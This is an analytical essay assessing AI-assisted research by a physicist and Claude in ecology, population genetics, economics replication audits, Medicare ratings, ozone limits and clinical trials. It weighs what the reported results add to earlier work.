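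On a real plot, many trees descend from the same few immigrants. Etienne's formula allows for this by applying the rule twice. The first round determines which trees share an immigrant ancestor, with $I = m(J-1)/(1-m)$ in place of θ for a plot of $J$ trees. The second round determines which of those ancestors belonged to the same species. If one newcomer in three is an immigrant, $I$ is 1 for our three trees, and

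$$P(\text{one species}) = \frac13\cdot 1 + \frac12\cdot\frac12 + \frac16\cdot\frac13 = \frac{23}{36} \approx 0.64.$$

The terms are for one, two and three immigrant ancestors. The plot's isolation has nearly doubled the chance of finding a single species.

Nobody knows how many immigrants founded each species on the plot, so the formula has to add up every possibility. Twenty species of 50 trees each give about $10^{34}$ combinations. A program can group these by the total number of immigrants, which leaves far fewer terms, but their coefficients are enormous. For a species with 1,000 trees, one coefficient has over 2,500 digits, and ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above $10^{308}$. Schwartz notes that the probability obeys an exact recurrence in the tree counts, although researchers usually estimate the probability by Monte Carlo.

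DeepTech深科技 reports that nobody had solved Etienne's equation on large real datasets in twenty years. This is plausible only if "large" means very large, because free programs that evaluate the formula for a single plot have existed since the 2000s. In *Species abundance, urn models, and neutrality*, Jérôme Chave also gives exact formulas for three neutral models and fits them to tree inventories from the Amazon, tropical Africa and Southeast Asia. Ecologists were therefore already doing exact calculations with neutral models, though Schwartz and Claude may well have taken them further.

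### Barro Colorado Island

Schwartz and Claude applied the calculation to Barro Colorado Island, in the Panama Canal, where Hubbell and Robin Foster had worked for decades. Hubbell and Foster were testing the idea that a forest is most diverse when falling trees open gaps in the canopy at an intermediate rate. Smithsonian Magazine's *New Light on Diversity* reports that this idea was too simple. Field workers have identified and measured every woody stem at least a centimetre thick on a 50-hectare plot on the island about every five years since the early 1980s.

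A single census is a weak test of neutral theory. Chave found that neutral models fit the regional inventories well for all except the few most abundant species, but a forest where species differ can produce similar counts. Repeated censuses are a much stronger test, because chance alone can change the counts only slowly.

In an example from Quanta Magazine, a small tree called *Inga marginata* had 400 individuals on a Panamanian plot in 2005 and nearly twice as many by 2010. If a tenth of the trees died in those five years, a lottery would produce about 40 deaths and about 40 replacements, each number varying by about six through luck. The total would typically change by about nine trees. Even if every tree had died and been replaced once, the typical change would be only about 20, far less than the actual increase of close to 400.

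According to DeepTech深科技, Schwartz and Claude found that the plot's mix of species changes 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows. Schwartz took the result to James O'Dwyer, a professor of plant biology and an expert on the theory. Zinner writes that O'Dwyer was impressed by the technical work but said it would likely "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew that real forests change too quickly for the theory.

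Earlier work by other ecologists supports him. In 2011 Ryan Chisholm examined censuses of more than 4,000 species in 12 forests, and Quanta Magazine reports that both the speed and the size of the changes were far from what neutral theory predicts. A year later, according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2012), Robert Ricklefs and Susanne Renner called their own findings "a nail in the coffin" of neutral theory. Ecologists who had read either study could have rejected a purely neutral model without knowing the exact ratio.

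They would not have needed exact arithmetic either. A Monte Carlo estimate with a 10 percent error would have put the ratio between about 4 and 5, and the conclusion would have been the same.

### Studying what chance leaves over

O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying the remainder, which should show the effects of selection, competition and differences between species. This fits an earlier paper he co-authored, which compares neutral theory to the ideal gas law, according to the University of Illinois (2016). That law describes most gases well, but physicists need more specific laws at low temperatures or high pressures.

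Suppose the lottery alone would typically change a species' count by nine trees, and the actual change is 4.5 times larger, or about 40. If the causes are independent, their variances add up, so the lottery accounts for 81 of a total variance of about 1,640, or 5 percent. But if 4.5 is a ratio of variances, the lottery accounts for 22 percent. The share left for other causes therefore depends on which kind of ratio 4.5 is, and DeepTech深科技 doesn't specify.

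The remainder can have several causes. A drought may kill a tenth of one species and spare the others. The species may also differ in their life histories, meaning how their trees grow, reproduce and die. For example, suppose two species each have 400 trees, and each tree leaves one surviving descendant on average. In the first species, descendants are spread randomly among the trees, so the count typically changes by about 20 in a generation. In the second, one tree in 50 leaves 50 descendants and the rest leave none, so the count typically changes by about 140, even though neither species has an advantage over the other.

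O'Dwyer had been working on life histories for years. Quanta Magazine's *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities* (2023) describes how he and his graduate student Kenneth Jops built a model that combines life histories with the randomness of neutral theory. Jops, Dalling and O'Dwyer (2025) then argued in *Life history is a key driver of temporal fluctuations in tropical tree abundances* that life histories largely explain why tropical tree numbers rise and fall.

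Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a minimal model of trees' life histories. According to DeepTech深科技, it agrees closely with the measurements from Panama, and the team is trying to extend it to other forests. DeepTech gives no figures for the fit, which would be important because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any set of censuses. The other forests should be a better test if the team does not refit the whole model for each one.

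The central idea of the new model thus appeared in O'Dwyer's papers before BootLoops existed. Claude may have made the model simpler, more accurate or quicker to build. The team could show this by comparing the new model's predictions with the 2025 model's on the same trees.

### Counting rare mutations

The genetics project started from the fact that harmful mutations tend to stay rare, because people who carry them have slightly fewer descendants. So biologists can estimate how harmful mutations are by counting how many people have each one.

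The site-frequency spectrum is a summary of these counts. For a sample of chromosomes, it lists how many mutations appear on exactly one of them, how many on exactly two, and so on. In 1992 Stanley Sawyer and Daniel Hartl published a theory that predicts the spectrum for mutations under natural selection. In a sample of $n$ chromosomes, the expected number of mutations that appear on exactly $i$ of them is

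$$E_i = \theta\binom{n}{i}\int_0^1 x^{i-1}(1-x)^{n-i-1}\,\frac{1-e^{-S(1-x)}}{1-e^{-S}}\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is a mutation's frequency in the whole population, and θ now measures the supply of new mutations. $S$ is the strength of selection, which is negative for harmful mutations. As $S$ approaches zero, the formula reduces to θ/$i$. The theory treats mutations as independent, so the actual numbers scatter around these averages as counts of rare, unrelated events do.

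For five chromosomes and θ = 1,000, the expected numbers are:

| Chromosomes with the mutation | No selection | Harmful mutations, $S = -10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 377 |
| 2 | 500 | 66 |
| 3 | 333 | 14 |
| 4 | 250 | 3 |

In a population of 10,000 people, $S = -10$ means that each copy of a mutation reduces a carrier's expected number of surviving children by 0.025 percent. This tiny disadvantage is enough to remove almost all of these mutations from the bottom row, which is why the spectrum is so informative.

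The formula is hard to evaluate for big samples. One way of calculating the last entry in the table includes the sum

$$2202.5 - 5947.2 + 5418.5 - 1660.8 = 13.0.$$

Numbers in the thousands nearly cancel, which magnifies any rounding error. With more chromosomes, there are more terms and the cancellation gets worse, until none of the usual sixteen digits is reliable. Schwartz writes that nobody could evaluate the spectrum accurately for strong selection and large samples. BootLoops avoids the problem by using exact fractions.

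Claude applied the exact solution to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation, which includes the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, so $n$ is about 1.46 million. DeepTech深科技 reports that Claude was very enthusiastic about the results, but Schwartz was unsure and wrote to three biologists. He eventually brought in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard, who liked the mathematical solution but thought the original problem had limited scientific value.

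The theory has problems that exact arithmetic cannot fix. Its basic form assumes a constant population size, but the human population has grown enormously. Growth produces many rare mutations, which a biologist who ignored it could mistake for evidence of selection. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a harmful mutation affects whether the DNA around it is passed on. Desai had published on such effects long before this project.

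The exact solution may still be useful for checking software. Biologists estimate how harmful mutations are with programs such as dadi, polyDFE and fastDFE, all of which use ordinary rounded arithmetic. Schwartz proposes using the exact spectra to find where the programs' results stop being accurate. This is a modest use, but it would probably help biologists with very large samples.

### Pairs of mutations and gene conversion

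Desai suggested studying pairs of nearby mutations on the same chromosome. If one mutation is on 40 percent of chromosomes and another is on 50 percent, then without any association both would appear on 20 percent. Nearby mutations usually appear together more or less often than that, because people inherit long stretches of DNA intact. The strength of the association depends on how often the two mutations have been separated over many generations.

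Crossing over is one process that separates two mutations. When the body makes eggs or sperm, the two copies of a chromosome can swap everything beyond some point. The farther apart the mutations are, the more likely that point is to fall between them.

In gene conversion, a cell repairs a break in one copy of a chromosome by overwriting a short stretch with the sequence from the other copy. Everything on either side stays where it was. This can also separate two mutations if the stretch includes only one of them.

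A simple formula for the chance per generation that these processes separate two sites $d$ bases apart is

$$cd + 2q\left(1 - e^{-d/L}\right),$$

where $c$ is the rate of crossing over per base, $q$ is the chance that gene conversion overwrites a given base, and $L$ is the average length of the stretch. Reasonable round numbers for humans are $c = 10^{-8}$, $q = 6\times10^{-6}$ and $L = 300$:

| Distance between sites | Crossing over, per million | Gene conversion, per million |
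|---|---|---|
| 100 bases | 1 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 bases | 10 | 11.6 |
| 100,000 bases | 1,000 | 12 |

Gene conversion is therefore more important for very close pairs, but hardly matters for distant ones.

Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs of nearby mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of DNA sequences. It borrowed several tools, including inequality certificates from computer-assisted mathematics. An inequality certificate is a proof that one quantity can't fall below another, written so that a program can easily check it. For example, rewriting $x^2 - 2x + 2$ as $(x-1)^2 + 1$ proves that the expression is never less than 1. According to DeepTech深科技, gene conversion explained about 95 percent of the pairs' departure from the standard model of ancestry.

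The 5.7 billion pairs are far from separate observations, because 113 people have only 226 copies of each chromosome and neighbouring pairs share most of their history. The evidence is therefore weaker than the number of pairs suggests. An adjustable rate of gene conversion could also compensate for other errors, such as a poor map of where crossing over happens. Geneticists can measure the rate of gene conversion directly by comparing parents' DNA with their children's. If that rate matched the one that best fits the Gambian data, the 95 percent would be much more convincing. The rate should also be similar in other populations, even those with very different histories.

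DeepTech深科技 adds that nearly all the classic statistical analyses of linked mutations, from reconstructions of ancient populations to the mapping of disease genes, ignored gene conversion. Many did, but population geneticists were well aware of it. In 2001 Richard Hudson and colleagues argued that gene conversion could help explain why nearby mutations in human DNA are less strongly associated than expected. One of the populations they studied was African. Hudson's widely used program for simulating genetic data has included gene conversion as an option since 2002.

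If the 95 percent holds up, the new contribution is a figure for how much gene conversion matters across the whole genome. The practical importance of gene conversion depends on which distances a method uses. Mapping a disease gene often relies on associations over tens of thousands of bases, where gene conversion makes little difference. But methods that use mutations a few hundred bases apart could be seriously wrong if they leave it out. The most useful next step would be to rerun some well-known analyses with gene conversion included and see whether any estimated dates or population sizes change.

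### What Claude and the experts each supplied

| | Forest | Human genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's first calculation | Probability of the tree counts under neutral theory | Expected spectrum of mutations under selection |
| Expert's opinion | Impressive, but many ecologists would shrug | Good mathematics, limited scientific value |
| Expert's question | What explains the changes that chance cannot? | How do nearby mutations depend on each other? |
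| Reported result | A life-history model that fits the Panama data | Gene conversion explains about 95 percent of the departure from the standard model |

Claude did most of the technical work before and after the experts joined. Schwartz joked that in the forest project he had become a "Claude operator" who translated its equations for O'Dwyer. O'Dwyer and Desai knew what their colleagues already believed and which questions remained open, and apparently neither had to correct the mathematics.

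In physics, Schwartz could usually tell at once whether a result Claude called a breakthrough was one, and often it wasn't, but in ecology or genetics he could only take Claude's word for it. His programs could check the arithmetic in any field, but no program could reveal that Chisholm had already found the same mismatch in 12 forests. Claude could presumably have found Chisholm's work if Schwartz had asked what ecologists already knew about the speed of change. The problem with the forest result therefore seems to be partly a failure to search the literature, which is easier to fix than a lack of scientific taste.

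### Correct but unremarkable

The two cases give fairly good support to Schwartz's claim that his first results outside physics were unremarkable. O'Dwyer's opinion agrees with what other ecologists had published, and Desai's fits the known limits of the 1992 theory. However, Schwartz is the source for both opinions.

Calling the work "correct" needs more caution, because Zinner notes that all 36 manuscripts are still being explored and verified. On 1 October Schwartz listed a companion manuscript with Desai about the exact spectrum, but none about the forest or the pairs of mutations. He therefore had less to show for the redirected projects than for the calculation that Desai found less interesting. Claude could also have misread a census table or kept mutations that were actually sequencing errors, and specialists who know the data are much more likely to notice such mistakes.

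The claim that experts made the results interesting is the hardest to test, because the experts became collaborators. A biologist who saw no promise in the work would have had little reason to join, so those who did probably thought better of it than their colleagues would. Both experts also steered the project towards subjects they already studied. That is a sensible way to use an expert, but another ecologist might have chosen a different question and found life histories no more exciting than the original ratio. The redirected results also have clear forerunners in O'Dwyer's work with Jops and in the research on gene conversion from 2001. Ecologists and geneticists with no stake in the project will have to decide whether the new versions add enough to that earlier work.

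A human newcomer would probably have made similar mistakes. Physicists have often entered biology with a powerful method and solved a problem that biologists no longer cared about. But such a physicist might spend a year on one result, while Schwartz and Claude could produce several in a summer. Each result then took up the time of a specialist like O'Dwyer or Desai, and Claude can't increase the number of such specialists.

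## Checking published numbers: economics papers, Medicare ratings and ozone limits

In ecology and genetics, Schwartz needed experts to tell him which questions were worth asking. He needs them less for an audit, which recomputes a published number from its stated inputs and rule, because someone in the field has already decided that the number matters and so set the model's target.

### Four possible verdicts

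Schwartz sorts the results of his audits into four classes. Suppose a report lists four schools' scores as 61, 64, 70 and 71, and then gives their average:

| Verdict | Average in the report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 66.5 | The four scores add up to 266, and 266/4 = 66.5 |
| Determined only under unstated conventions | 66 | Some software rounds 66.5 to the nearest even number, but the rule most people learn at school gives 67 |
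| Undetermined | 66.8 | If the authors rounded the scores before printing them, the true average could be anywhere from 66 to 67 |
| Cannot be examined | Any number | The report leaves out the scores |

There is no class for a number that is simply wrong, such as an average of 65. For such a number, Schwartz states which criterion he applied, where in the calculation the discrepancy arises and how large it is, so that a reader can repeat the comparison. His program Recount uses exact fractions, so the auditor's rounding can't be the cause of the discrepancy.

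### An AI data editor for economics

Economists often publish the data and programs behind an article's results in a replication package, which leading journals require. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* also requires a data editor to check whether the package reproduces the results. These checks take a lot of work. The data editor reports that the laboratory doing them handles about 400 articles a year and has written 4,470 reports on 2,791 manuscripts, since many packages need a second round.

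Schwartz worked with the economists Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro on what DeepTech深科技 calls an "AI data editor". In September 2026 they released a working paper on 4,452 articles published since 2000 in the five leading general economics journals. The human laboratory would need about eleven years to cover that many at 400 a year.

The workflow starts from an article, its online appendix and its replication package. According to DeepTech深科技, the system translated about 30,000 programs, roughly seven per article, from commercial software such as MATLAB and Stata into open-source languages. It then ran them and compared the results with nearly every number in the articles' tables. After that, it looked for fragile results, faster methods and possible extensions. Schwartz and colleagues report these counts:

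| Finding | Articles |
|---|---|
| A discrepancy in the article or its appendix | 3,460 of 4,452 |
| Removing one unit of data changes an estimate by more than 100 percent | 963 of 1,908 tested |
| Better programming improves a calculation | 1,535, more than tenfold in speed in 252 |
| Better mathematics or a better algorithm improves a calculation | 1,324, more than tenfold in 308 |
| A possible extension of the analysis | 923 |

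The counts may still change, because the computing was largely complete for the articles themselves but less so for the appendices.

### Why one mismatch means little

The 3,460 articles are 78 percent of the total, which sounds alarming. But an article can contain hundreds of numbers, and one mismatch is enough to put it on the list. If each of $n$ numbers has an independent chance $p$ of not matching, the chance of at least one mismatch is

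$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 300 numbers and $p = 0.005$, the chance of at least one mismatch is 78 percent. So the same headline figure could come from a literature in which 99.5 percent of the numbers are right and a typical flagged article has about two mismatches. Real mismatches probably cluster, since one wrong file can spoil a whole table, and flagged articles would then have more mismatches each. The count of flagged articles alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

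It also depends on what counts as a match. If a table prints 0.035, a program that returns 0.0347 agrees with it after rounding, but one that returns 0.0344 does not. Under a strict rule, 0.0344 is a mismatch, although the difference would not change any reader's mind about the economics.

Counting claims instead of articles gives a very different impression. In *Computational Reproducibility and Robustness of Empirical Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the analyses of 110 recent articles and found that over 85 percent of published claims were computationally reproducible. The two results are compatible, because an article can have a sound main claim and a wrong digit in its appendix.

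Economists most want to know how many mismatches affect a main result, but Schwartz and colleagues do not separate these from minor slips when they summarise their findings. They say the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles, though they did have a language model evaluate a sample, mainly to judge how stable the conclusions were.

Most of the 3,460 articles probably don't have a serious mistake. The Economist and Refine, a company that verifies research, reviewed 100 papers newly accepted by the top five journals, according to an article quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026). AI models and a human reviewer flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. That rate doesn't apply directly to Schwartz's collection, because Refine reviewed whole papers and did not just recompute their tables. Its papers were also new, while many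 of Schwartz's date from before the association appointed its first data editor in 2018.

### Mistakes by the auditor

The workflow itself may have caused some of the mismatches. Translating code from one statistical program to another can change the results because the programs have different defaults. For example, Stata applies a small-sample correction when it calculates robust standard errors for an ordinary regression. With 50 observations and five coefficients, the correction multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{50/45}$, or about 1.05. A translation that omitted it would return 0.200 where the article correctly reports 0.211.

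A translated program like this runs without an error message, so the mistake is hard to notice. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all the failures in which a program crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which the program ran and returned a wrong value.

An audit's matches are therefore more reliable than its mismatches. If a translated program reproduces every number in a table, the translation and the table are both very probably faithful to the original program, but a mismatch could come from an error in either. Even if the workflow wrongly flagged only one number in a thousand, about 26 percent of accurate articles with 300 numbers would end up on the list.

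An error checker can be measured by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark for AI systems that look for errors in policy research. Recall rose from around 30 percent with the first reasoning models to 99 percent in July 2026, with OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol on papers that each contained a single error.

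A checker with high recall can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 articles contain 300 numbers each, and 1,500 of those numbers are wrong. A checker with 99 percent recall finds 1,485 of the errors. If it also wrongly flags half a percent of the 298,500 correct numbers, it adds about 1,492 false alarms, so about half its flags are wrong. To measure precision here, someone could take a random sample of flagged numbers and run the articles' original programs in the original software. Articles that human data editors had already checked would make a good control group.

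Many real mismatches also have ordinary causes. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists files that authors forgot to share, file names that no longer match the code, and values that come from code outside the package. These problems don't make a finding false, though authors should fix them. Metacheck checks for them without a language model, so journals could catch some of them more cheaply.

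### Fragile results and faster programs

The test that removes one unit of data is closer to a test of the economics. Suppose a programme raises average income by 21 dollars in one village and lowers it by 1 dollar in each of ten others. The average effect across the villages is a gain of 1 dollar, but without the first village it is a loss of 1 dollar, a change of 200 percent. A policymaker would want to know that the result depends on one village.

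About half the articles tested had an estimate that moved by more than 100 percent. But an estimate near zero can easily move that much. A change from 0.01 to 0.03 is a 200 percent increase, even though both numbers may mean there was little effect. The count would be more informative if it covered only main results whose sign or statistical significance changed.

The speed-ups are the best evidence here for Schwartz's idea that models can carry methods between fields. In 1,324 articles, the workflow sped up the calculation with known mathematics, such as an exact formula in place of an approximation, rather than only with more efficient programming. In 308 of these, or 7 percent of the whole collection, the gain was more than tenfold. The benefit depends on the original running time, since an economist gains a lot from cutting a week to an afternoon but hardly anything from cutting two seconds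 to a fifth of a second.

The economist Tyler Cowen posted the paper's abstract on his blog on 1 October. Cowen (2026), in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, predicted that papers will eventually become secondary in some cases. Readers might then work directly with the data and code and have a model vary the analysis. This would make a reliable package more important.

### Where Medicare draws the line between stars

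Schwartz's three smaller audits concern public health. He explains how they work in the BootLoops paper and reports the results in companion manuscripts, which he wrote alone.

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, gives private plans one to five stars, and the ratings affect billions of dollars in payments. Plans receive a score on each quality measure, and boundaries called cut points divide the scores into groups, one for each star rating. The rule is to make the scores within each group as similar as possible by minimising the sum of the squared distances between each score and its group's average.

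Three plans score 70, 74 and 80 and must be split into two groups. A common shortcut starts from some grouping and moves each plan to the group with the nearest average until nothing changes. If it starts with 70 alone, the other group's average is 77. The plan with 74 is 3 points from that average and 4 points from 70, so it stays where it is and the program stops. The squared distances from the group averages then total 9 + 9 = 18. The best grouping puts 74 with 70, for a total of 4 + 4 = 8, so the shortcut has left the middle plan in the wrong group.

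With 500 plans and five groups, there are about 2.6 billion ways to place the cut points. The exact method from 1958 avoids trying them one by one. If $D_k(n)$ is the smallest total for dividing the lowest $n$ scores into $k$ groups, then

$$D_k(n) = \min_{j<n}\bigl[D_{k-1}(j) + S(j+1,n)\bigr],$$

where $S(j+1,n)$ is the total for putting all the scores after the $j$th into one group. The program tries every position $j$ for the last cut and looks up the best division of the scores below it, which it has already worked out. About half a million such steps are enough, and the result is certain to be the minimum.

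The title of Schwartz's manuscript, *Stars misaligned*, suggests that at least some official cut points miss the optimum. A fair comparison has to include the other steps in Medicare's procedure, which also clusters random subsets of the plans and averages the resulting cut points, so an official cut point need not be the optimum of any single clustering. The actuarial consultancy Wakely (2024) explains that since the 2024 ratings, Medicare has also removed extreme outliers before clustering. This raised many cut points because more of the outliers were at the low end.

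The same small example shows why. With a fourth plan added at a score of 40, the best two groups are that plan alone and the other three together. Removing it moves the boundary from below 70 to above 74. Decisions like whether to include that score may matter more to a plan than whether the clustering program found the exact minimum.

### Ozone and the last digit

US law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion. Whether a site complies depends on its design value. To calculate this, regulators take the highest eight-hour average from each day, find the fourth-highest of these daily readings in each year, and average the results over three years. They then truncate the design value, dropping any fraction of a part per billion instead of rounding.

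If a site's three yearly readings are 70, 71 and 71, the average is 70.67. The site complies because the average is truncated to 70, but it would fail if the average were rounded to 71.

Regulators also truncate the hourly readings and the eight-hour averages. Truncation can remove up to almost 1 part per billion at the first step, 7/8 at the second and 2/3 at the third, so a site whose true average was 72.5 could still comply. Truncation never raises a number, so it can only help a site pass. To find out how many real sites it helps, Schwartz repeats the whole calculation from the public monitoring data.

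Exact arithmetic is useful here even though the calculations are simple, because truncation can magnify a tiny rounding error. In Python, for example, multiplying 0.29 by 100 and dropping the decimals gives 28, because the computed product is slightly less than 29. A similar error in the calculation for an ozone monitor could change a failure to a pass.

A site that passes only because of truncation still complies with the law, so the audit would measure the effect of a policy choice, not expose a mistake. The California Air Resources Board, by contrast, generally rounds its readings, and the state has its own eight-hour limit of 70 parts per billion. Under federal rules, regulators round coarse-particle readings to the nearest 10 micrograms per cubic metre, according to a summary by Iowa DNR, the state's environmental agency. An audit can show how each convention changes the list of polluted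 places, but it can't determine how much ozone is acceptable.

### Error rates of clinical trials

Before a trial begins, statisticians work out, usually by simulation, how often its rules would lead to approval of a useless drug and how often they would lead to approval of a good one. Schwartz compares simulated estimates for published designs with exact calculations. His manuscript covers Bayesian designs and adaptive designs, which adjust the trial as results arrive.

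In the earlier example of a trial with 20 patients, a useless drug had a 3.2 percent chance of passing if 20 percent of patients improved anyway and doctors required at least eight improvements. Suppose the doctors now also stop after the first ten patients unless at least three have improved. The exact chance falls to

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10} P(k \text{ of the first ten improve})\times P(\text{at least } 8-k \text{ of the next ten improve}) \approx 3.0\%.$$

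A simulation of 5,000 trials would come close to this, with a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. This error matters when a design is near its permitted limit. If the limit is 5 percent and the true rate is 5.3 percent, about one simulation in six will put the design within the limit. A statistician who tries ten such designs, all of them over the limit, has about an 85 percent chance of finding at least one that passes.

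The exact calculation removes this danger, but so would a million simulated trials, which take little time for a simple design. Exact methods would help most with complicated designs that are slow to simulate. Neither method helps if the assumptions are wrong. If 30 percent of patients improve without treatment instead of the assumed 20, the same trial would continue with a useless drug about 21 percent of the time.

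### A correct number from a bad method

An audit can show that a number follows from its inputs and rule, and it can often find the step that introduced an error. It can't show that the inputs are accurate or the rule sensible. For example, an economist might compare the wages of graduates and non-graduates and attribute the whole gap to university. That result could be reproducible even if some of the gap exists because graduates came from richer families.

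The result of an audit also depends on which data it starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2 percent of articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4 percent when they started from the raw data. Many of the possible errors occur while researchers exclude participants and construct variables, and an audit that starts from cleaned data will miss them.

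Other tests can go further. In the study of 110 articles, only 72 percent of statistically significant estimates remained significant when the researchers varied the analysis. Schwartz and colleagues also cite work by Muravyev, who used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases and re-estimated 1,005 of them on later data. This is a much harder test than checking that a table adds up, because the findings have to hold in years their authors never saw.

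### Whether audits suit models better than discovery

Audits closely fit Schwartz's description of a Claude-shaped problem because the question is precise, the method is known, and the main obstacle is labour. Xu and Yang (2026) explain in *Scaling Reproducibility* that large-scale reanalysis remains costly because replication packages differ so much in structure, software and documentation. An agent can work through these differences without tiring, and there is clearly demand for the results, since journals already employ people to do the same job.

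Research on AI-written papers also supports using AI for audits, which require a lot of execution but hardly any new ideas. In the article Cowen quotes, The Economist describes a comparison of AI-written economics papers with published ones, which found that they differed mostly in their ideas rather than their execution.

Yet models may still need help with the harder part of checking, which is finding the flaw. The same article describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University on papers in economic theory. AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw, but did not reliably replace the human judgement that located it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people with AI assistance were no better at reproducing social science results than people without it. That manuscript dates from March 2026, before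 Claude Fable 5, so newer models might do better.

A model that fails to discover anything wastes some of its user's time and computing, but one that wrongly flags a published article makes the author find old files, perhaps buy an old version of the software, and defend a correct result. Journals could avoid much of this by running the workflow on new submissions, while authors still have everything installed and can answer a query in an afternoon.

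## The 36 manuscripts as a body of work

The audit of 4,452 economics articles is one of the 36 manuscripts that Schwartz and 19 collaborators finished in the summer of 2026. Schwartz offers the whole collection as evidence for his advice. The total is impressive but harder to interpret than any single result, because it depends on what he counted and left out.

### What the count includes

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz cites seventeen companion manuscripts, plus the paper on the Watson integral that was still in preparation. The economics paper appeared separately. Together these make 19:

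| Field | Subject | Authors besides Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | Feynman integrals (three manuscripts), and the reduction program Seedling | None |
| String theory | Flux vacua | None |
| Numerical computing | The ball arithmetic program Baller | None |
| Mathematics | The Watson integral (in preparation) | Elkies, Grimm |
| Evolutionary biology | Exact evidence for trees, and the program JaCK & Jill | Edwards, Lewis |
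| Statistics | Mixture models | Sen |
| Cell biology | Genes that switch on in bursts | Hemberg |
| Population genetics | Mutations under selection | Desai |
| Earth history | The rise of oxygen | Johnston |
| Economics | Audit of published articles | Andrews, Shapiro |
| Health | Medicare ratings, and clinical trial designs | None |
| Air quality | The ozone limit | None |
| Texts | Shared authorship, and the Voynich manuscript | None |

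If all 19 belong to the 36, the other 17 are missing from the table. The forest project is probably one of those 17, since DeepTech深科技 lists ecology among the fields, along with cosmology and linguistics.

The seventeen companion manuscripts cover about thirteen subjects, because four concern Feynman integrals and two concern evolutionary trees. The economics paper, by contrast, counts as one manuscript although it involved rerunning thousands of articles. The number of fields also depends on how they are classified. Anthropic's summary of Schwartz's essay mentions ecology, population genetics and "a dozen other fields", while DeepTech深科技 gives 18. Counting physics and biology as one field each would give far fewer.

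Not all of the manuscripts test the toolkit. DeepTech深科技 notes that some projects moved away from exact calculation to other work that suited Claude, citing the economics audit as an example. Those projects are evidence for Schwartz's advice about choosing problems, but not for BootLoops.

Schwartz wrote the manuscript on the rise of oxygen with David Johnston, a geochemist at Harvard. More than two billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none, an event geologists call the Great Oxidation. In 2006 Colin Goldblatt and colleagues proposed that the atmosphere has two stable states, one with very little oxygen and one with much more, so that a small change in conditions could tip it from one to the other. Schwartz and Johnston study a minimal model of the ocean and atmosphere. A computer search for the model's equilibria, the oxygen levels at which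 production and removal balance, can report a false one because of rounding error, so they use the Krawczyk test to prove that the equilibria exist. Geologists would still have to judge from ancient rocks whether the model's equations describe the early Earth.

The Seedling manuscript is much more technical. Reducing a family of Feynman integrals can involve millions of integrals, and a computer may run out of memory after days of work. Seedling predicts the computing resources a reduction will need and sets how much of it to do at a time. Few people outside the field will care about this, but it will matter to physicists who have lost a week of work to a crashed reduction.

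### Which manuscripts had an expert

Eight of the 19 manuscripts have authors besides Schwartz, ten people in all. He is the sole author of the other eleven. The lack of a coauthor hardly matters for the four on Feynman integrals, because he is the expert. He can probably also judge most of what Claude produced in string theory and numerical computing, which are close to his own work.

The remaining five are about Medicare ratings, clinical trials, ozone, disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript. Schwartz says that results outside physics almost always needed an expert to make them interesting, so these five deserve the most doubt. The Medicare and ozone papers deserve less of it, because the government has fixed the rule and the calculation only has to follow it. The papers on disputed authorship and the Voynich manuscript deserve the most doubt of the five, because someone has to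 decide how much a playwright's vocabulary varies from scene to scene, or what a plausible medieval cipher looks like, and no program in BootLoops can do that.

Schwartz may have had help that the author lists don't show. In his acknowledgments he thanks 23 people for "advice and collaboration", without saying who did which. They include the linguist Joe Pater and the political scientist Gary King, who appear on none of the 19 manuscripts. A linguist's advice could have improved the authorship study a great deal. But an adviser isn't responsible for the result the way a co-author is, and may have seen only part of it.

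### Four hundred candidates

Many of the 400 or so candidate questions probably came from looking for new uses of methods that already worked in another field.

Candidates of this kind are easy to generate. The project's website lists over fifty tools, and pairing each with each of 18 fields gives at least 900 combinations before anyone has thought of a specific question. Most of these would make no sense, so Claude and Schwartz can't be faulted for dropping most of their candidates.

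Thirty-six out of 400 is 9 percent. It is tempting to read this as a success rate, but its meaning depends on why the other 364 candidates fell away, which neither DeepTech深科技 nor the BootLoops paper explains:

| Main reason for dropping candidates | What the 9 percent would then mean |
|---|---|
| A quick look showed that the question was solved already or uninteresting | The screening worked, but the figure says little about Claude's ability |
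| Claude tried and got nowhere | Claude succeeds on about one question in eleven |
| Claude's answer failed a check | Claude is often wrong, though the checks catch it |
| The answer was correct but dull | Correct answers are common and useful ones are rare |
| The summer ended | The yield would have been higher with more time |

The truth is presumably a mixture. Four hundred candidates in three months is more than four a day, so most decisions were probably quick. Schwartz's remarks about correct but unremarkable results suggest that dullness was also a common reason.

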